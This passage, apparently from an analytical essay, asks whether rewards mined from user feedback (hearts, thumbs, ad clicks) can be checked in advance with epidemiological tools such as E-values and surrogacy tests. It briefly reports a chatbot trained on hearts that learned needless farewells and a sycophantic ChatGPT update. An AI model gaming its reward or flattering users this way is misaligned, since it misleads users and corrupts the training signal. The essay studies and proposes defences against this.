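If few users return, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, and the E-value is about 1.37. Han and colleagues don't say how many users returned, but both figures are low.

Users' keenness, for example, could be a strong enough confounder. Suppose keen users make up 60% of the people who give a heart to one response in ten and 40% of those who give none. If 60% of keen users and 50% of other users return, the odds ratio is 1.08 even though hearts make no difference. Meta's adjustment for first-day prompts would capture some of this keenness, but probably not all.

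The E-value also depends on the unit. The same data give 1.07 for a 1-point rise in the share of hearts and 2.30 for a rise from 0% to 100%. Ten points is a sensible unit because it compares someone who gives a heart to one response in ten with someone who gives none. A larger unit would raise the E-value without strengthening the evidence, since people who differ more in how often they give hearts probably also differ more in keenness.

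By the same method, the E-value is 1.18 for thumbs-up and 1.23 for thumbs-down. Hearts had the strongest link with returning, but their E-value is only slightly higher. Han and colleagues report that all three links were statistically significant but give no confidence intervals, so we can't calculate how much confounding would make them insignificant.

### Three rewards side by side

To check for false alarms, we also need a mined reward that worked. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new wording for advertisements. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same image, title and target audience. The team labelled the text with the higher click rate in each pair as better, and trained a reward model on these labels.

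In a ten-week test, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, although AdLlama had not been directly rewarded for this.

The entries in the table are inferences from what the companies published. None of the three teams ran the full set of tests.

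| Test | Hearts (Meta's chatbot) | Thumbs (ChatGPT) | Clicks (AdLlama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does feedback depend on the user or situation? | Warning: hearts cluster in emotional chats and at the end of conversations | Not published | Mostly avoided by comparing texts for the same ad |
| Does the score respond to things that shouldn't matter? | Warning: farewells. Little sign of a length bias | Not published | Warning: long texts, so the team added a length penalty |
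| Does the signal track a separate benefit across A/B tests? | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| E-value | About 1.24: weak | No estimate to use | No estimate to use |
| Result of training | More hearts, needless goodbyes, lower helpfulness score | Sycophantic update withdrawn; the reward's share of the blame is uncertain | More clicks; effect on purchases not published |

The tests partly distinguish the heart case from the ad-click case. The ad team removed most of the selection bias before training by comparing texts for the same ad. Some may remain, because Facebook's delivery system tends to favour the version that is doing better and may show the two versions to different people. The team also found and corrected a bias towards long texts.

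The third row is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to make a convenient reward. If missing evidence about the real benefit counts as a warning, it applies to all three rewards, including the one that worked. Without data on purchases, we can't tell whether that was a false alarm, because the reward "worked" only in the sense that it was mined from clicks and produced more clicks. The heart reward also worked by that standard.

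The thumbs column is mostly empty because OpenAI has published little about that reward. The company's staff could presumably have filled in the column before the release. They might have started by checking whether the score rose when a response agreed with a user's mistake.

### Hindsight and false alarms

Warning signs are easy to find once we know what went wrong. Before training, anyone with Meta's data could have found that messages containing "bye" got more hearts. But the data contained thousands of other phrases, and the researchers seem to have looked up this one only after their chatbot started using it too often. A fairer test would be to list, before training, the phrases most strongly associated with hearts and ask people which have nothing to do with quality. "Bye" might well have been on that list, but we can't be sure anyone would have acted on it.

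The table has the same weakness because its entries come from people who already knew the results. The medical signs also came from studying known failures, and even there they predicted individual failures poorly.

A test that nearly every reward fails is of little use, even if it catches all the bad ones. Suppose 20 of 100 rewards are misleading, and a test flags all 20 but also flags 64 of the 80 good ones. Only 24% of the flagged rewards are misleading, barely more than the 20% among all 100. The edits in *reWordBench* may have this problem if developers use them as a pass-or-fail test, because accuracy fell for all ten reward models.

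The size of the failure is more informative. In the length check, FsfairX's accuracy differed by 17 points between long and short answers, while GRM's differed by less than one point. Selection bias and reliance on proxies are so common in mined data that developers should expect to find some of both. The tests are therefore more useful for comparing candidate rewards, or finding something to repair, than for sorting rewards into safe and unsafe.

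### Are the tests necessary when A/B tests are cheap?

Doctors relied on observational studies of hormone therapy for years because a trial was slow and expensive, whereas a chatbot company can start an A/B test within a week. If that test measures the right outcome for long enough, its result should outweigh any warning sign from the logs.

That condition often isn't met. A week-long test can't detect a harm that takes months to appear, and OpenAI's tests didn't measure sycophancy. Frequent retraining also makes it harder to test every version. At Cursor's fastest rate, more than 30 versions of its coding model could come out during a week-long test. Jackson and colleagues first run each version through automated evaluations, which are quicker but don't involve users.

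Cheap A/B tests also make the surrogacy check possible. A large technology company may already have hundreds of suitable experiments, far more than medical researchers usually have for one class of drugs.

### Is text too varied for the comparison?

A drug trial compares a particular dose of a particular drug with something else. A reward model has to score any text a language model might write, which is far more than anyone could test. A response can also be encouraging in many ways, some helpful and some not, so "more encouraging" isn't a single treatment. An E-value for the link between hearts and returning therefore doesn't show whether a particular response deserves its high score.

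I think this objection is right about the limits of E-values and A/B tests, which apply to one signal or one version at a time. It also means that a reward model that passes tests on 28 kinds of edit could still fail on a 29th. Over-optimisation makes this worse, because training tends to find the responses that the reward model overrates.

Researchers can change text much more freely than they can change patients. A developer can write two versions of a response that differ only in a farewell and randomly choose which one each user sees, whereas nobody can make a woman who chose hormones otherwise identical to one who didn't. Such experiments can settle questions about particular features that observational data would leave open, though they don't cover every possible text.

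### How to find out whether the signs work

No study appears to have measured how accurately these warning signs predict which mined rewards will fail. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It calculated 12 measures of reward-model performance in 12 subject areas, trained language models on the rewards, and had people compare the models' answers on a public website to see which measures best predicted their preferences. This is the right kind of design, but it tested measures such as accuracy, not signs of selection bias or poor surrogacy. People's preferences between answers may also share some of the faults of likes.

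A study of the medical warning signs would need a set of mined rewards chosen without regard to how they turned out. Several companies might agree to include every reward they seriously consider over two years, perhaps 100 in total. Before training on each reward, a separate team would run the tests and register the results and the threshold for a warning.

The companies would then have to train on all the rewards, or on a random sample of them, including those that failed the tests. Otherwise nobody would learn how many warnings were false alarms. Medical researchers have this problem when they run trials only on treatments they already doubt. Some of the rewards might be harmful, so the tests with users would need to start small and stop early if the results were bad.

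For each reward, a trial would randomly assign users to a chatbot trained with it or to one trained the same way without it. The main outcome should be something other than the feedback the reward came from. It could combine blind ratings of randomly chosen conversations, checks for false statements and flattery, and a survey asking users some weeks later whether the chatbot's help had been useful. The analysis should include everyone assigned to a version, even people who stopped using it. A reward would fail if the feedback improved but the main outcome didn't improve by at least a margin set in advance.

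The researchers could then report what share of the failed rewards and what share of the good ones each sign had flagged. They should compare the signs with simpler predictors, such as benchmark accuracy or the hunches of experienced testers, which would have done well in the case of ChatGPT. Even 100 rewards would give only rough estimates. If 30 failed and a sign flagged 24 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. Rewards mined from the same log would also tend to fail together, making the true uncertainty larger.

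A cheaper version could use A/B tests that companies have already run. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes using past experiments to count how often a metric misses a real effect, finds one that isn't there, or gets the direction wrong. Researchers could apply the same method to mined rewards, as long as the people judging the warning signs didn't know the results of the experiments. But companies mostly test rewards that already look promising, so the past experiments would include few of the rewards that a careful team had rejected.

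Simulations need even fewer resources. Researchers could add biases of different sizes to artificial feedback, like the feedback Wang and colleagues used to test ImplicitRM, and see which tests detect them. This would show whether a test can find a particular bias, but not how often that bias occurs in real feedback or how much harm it does.
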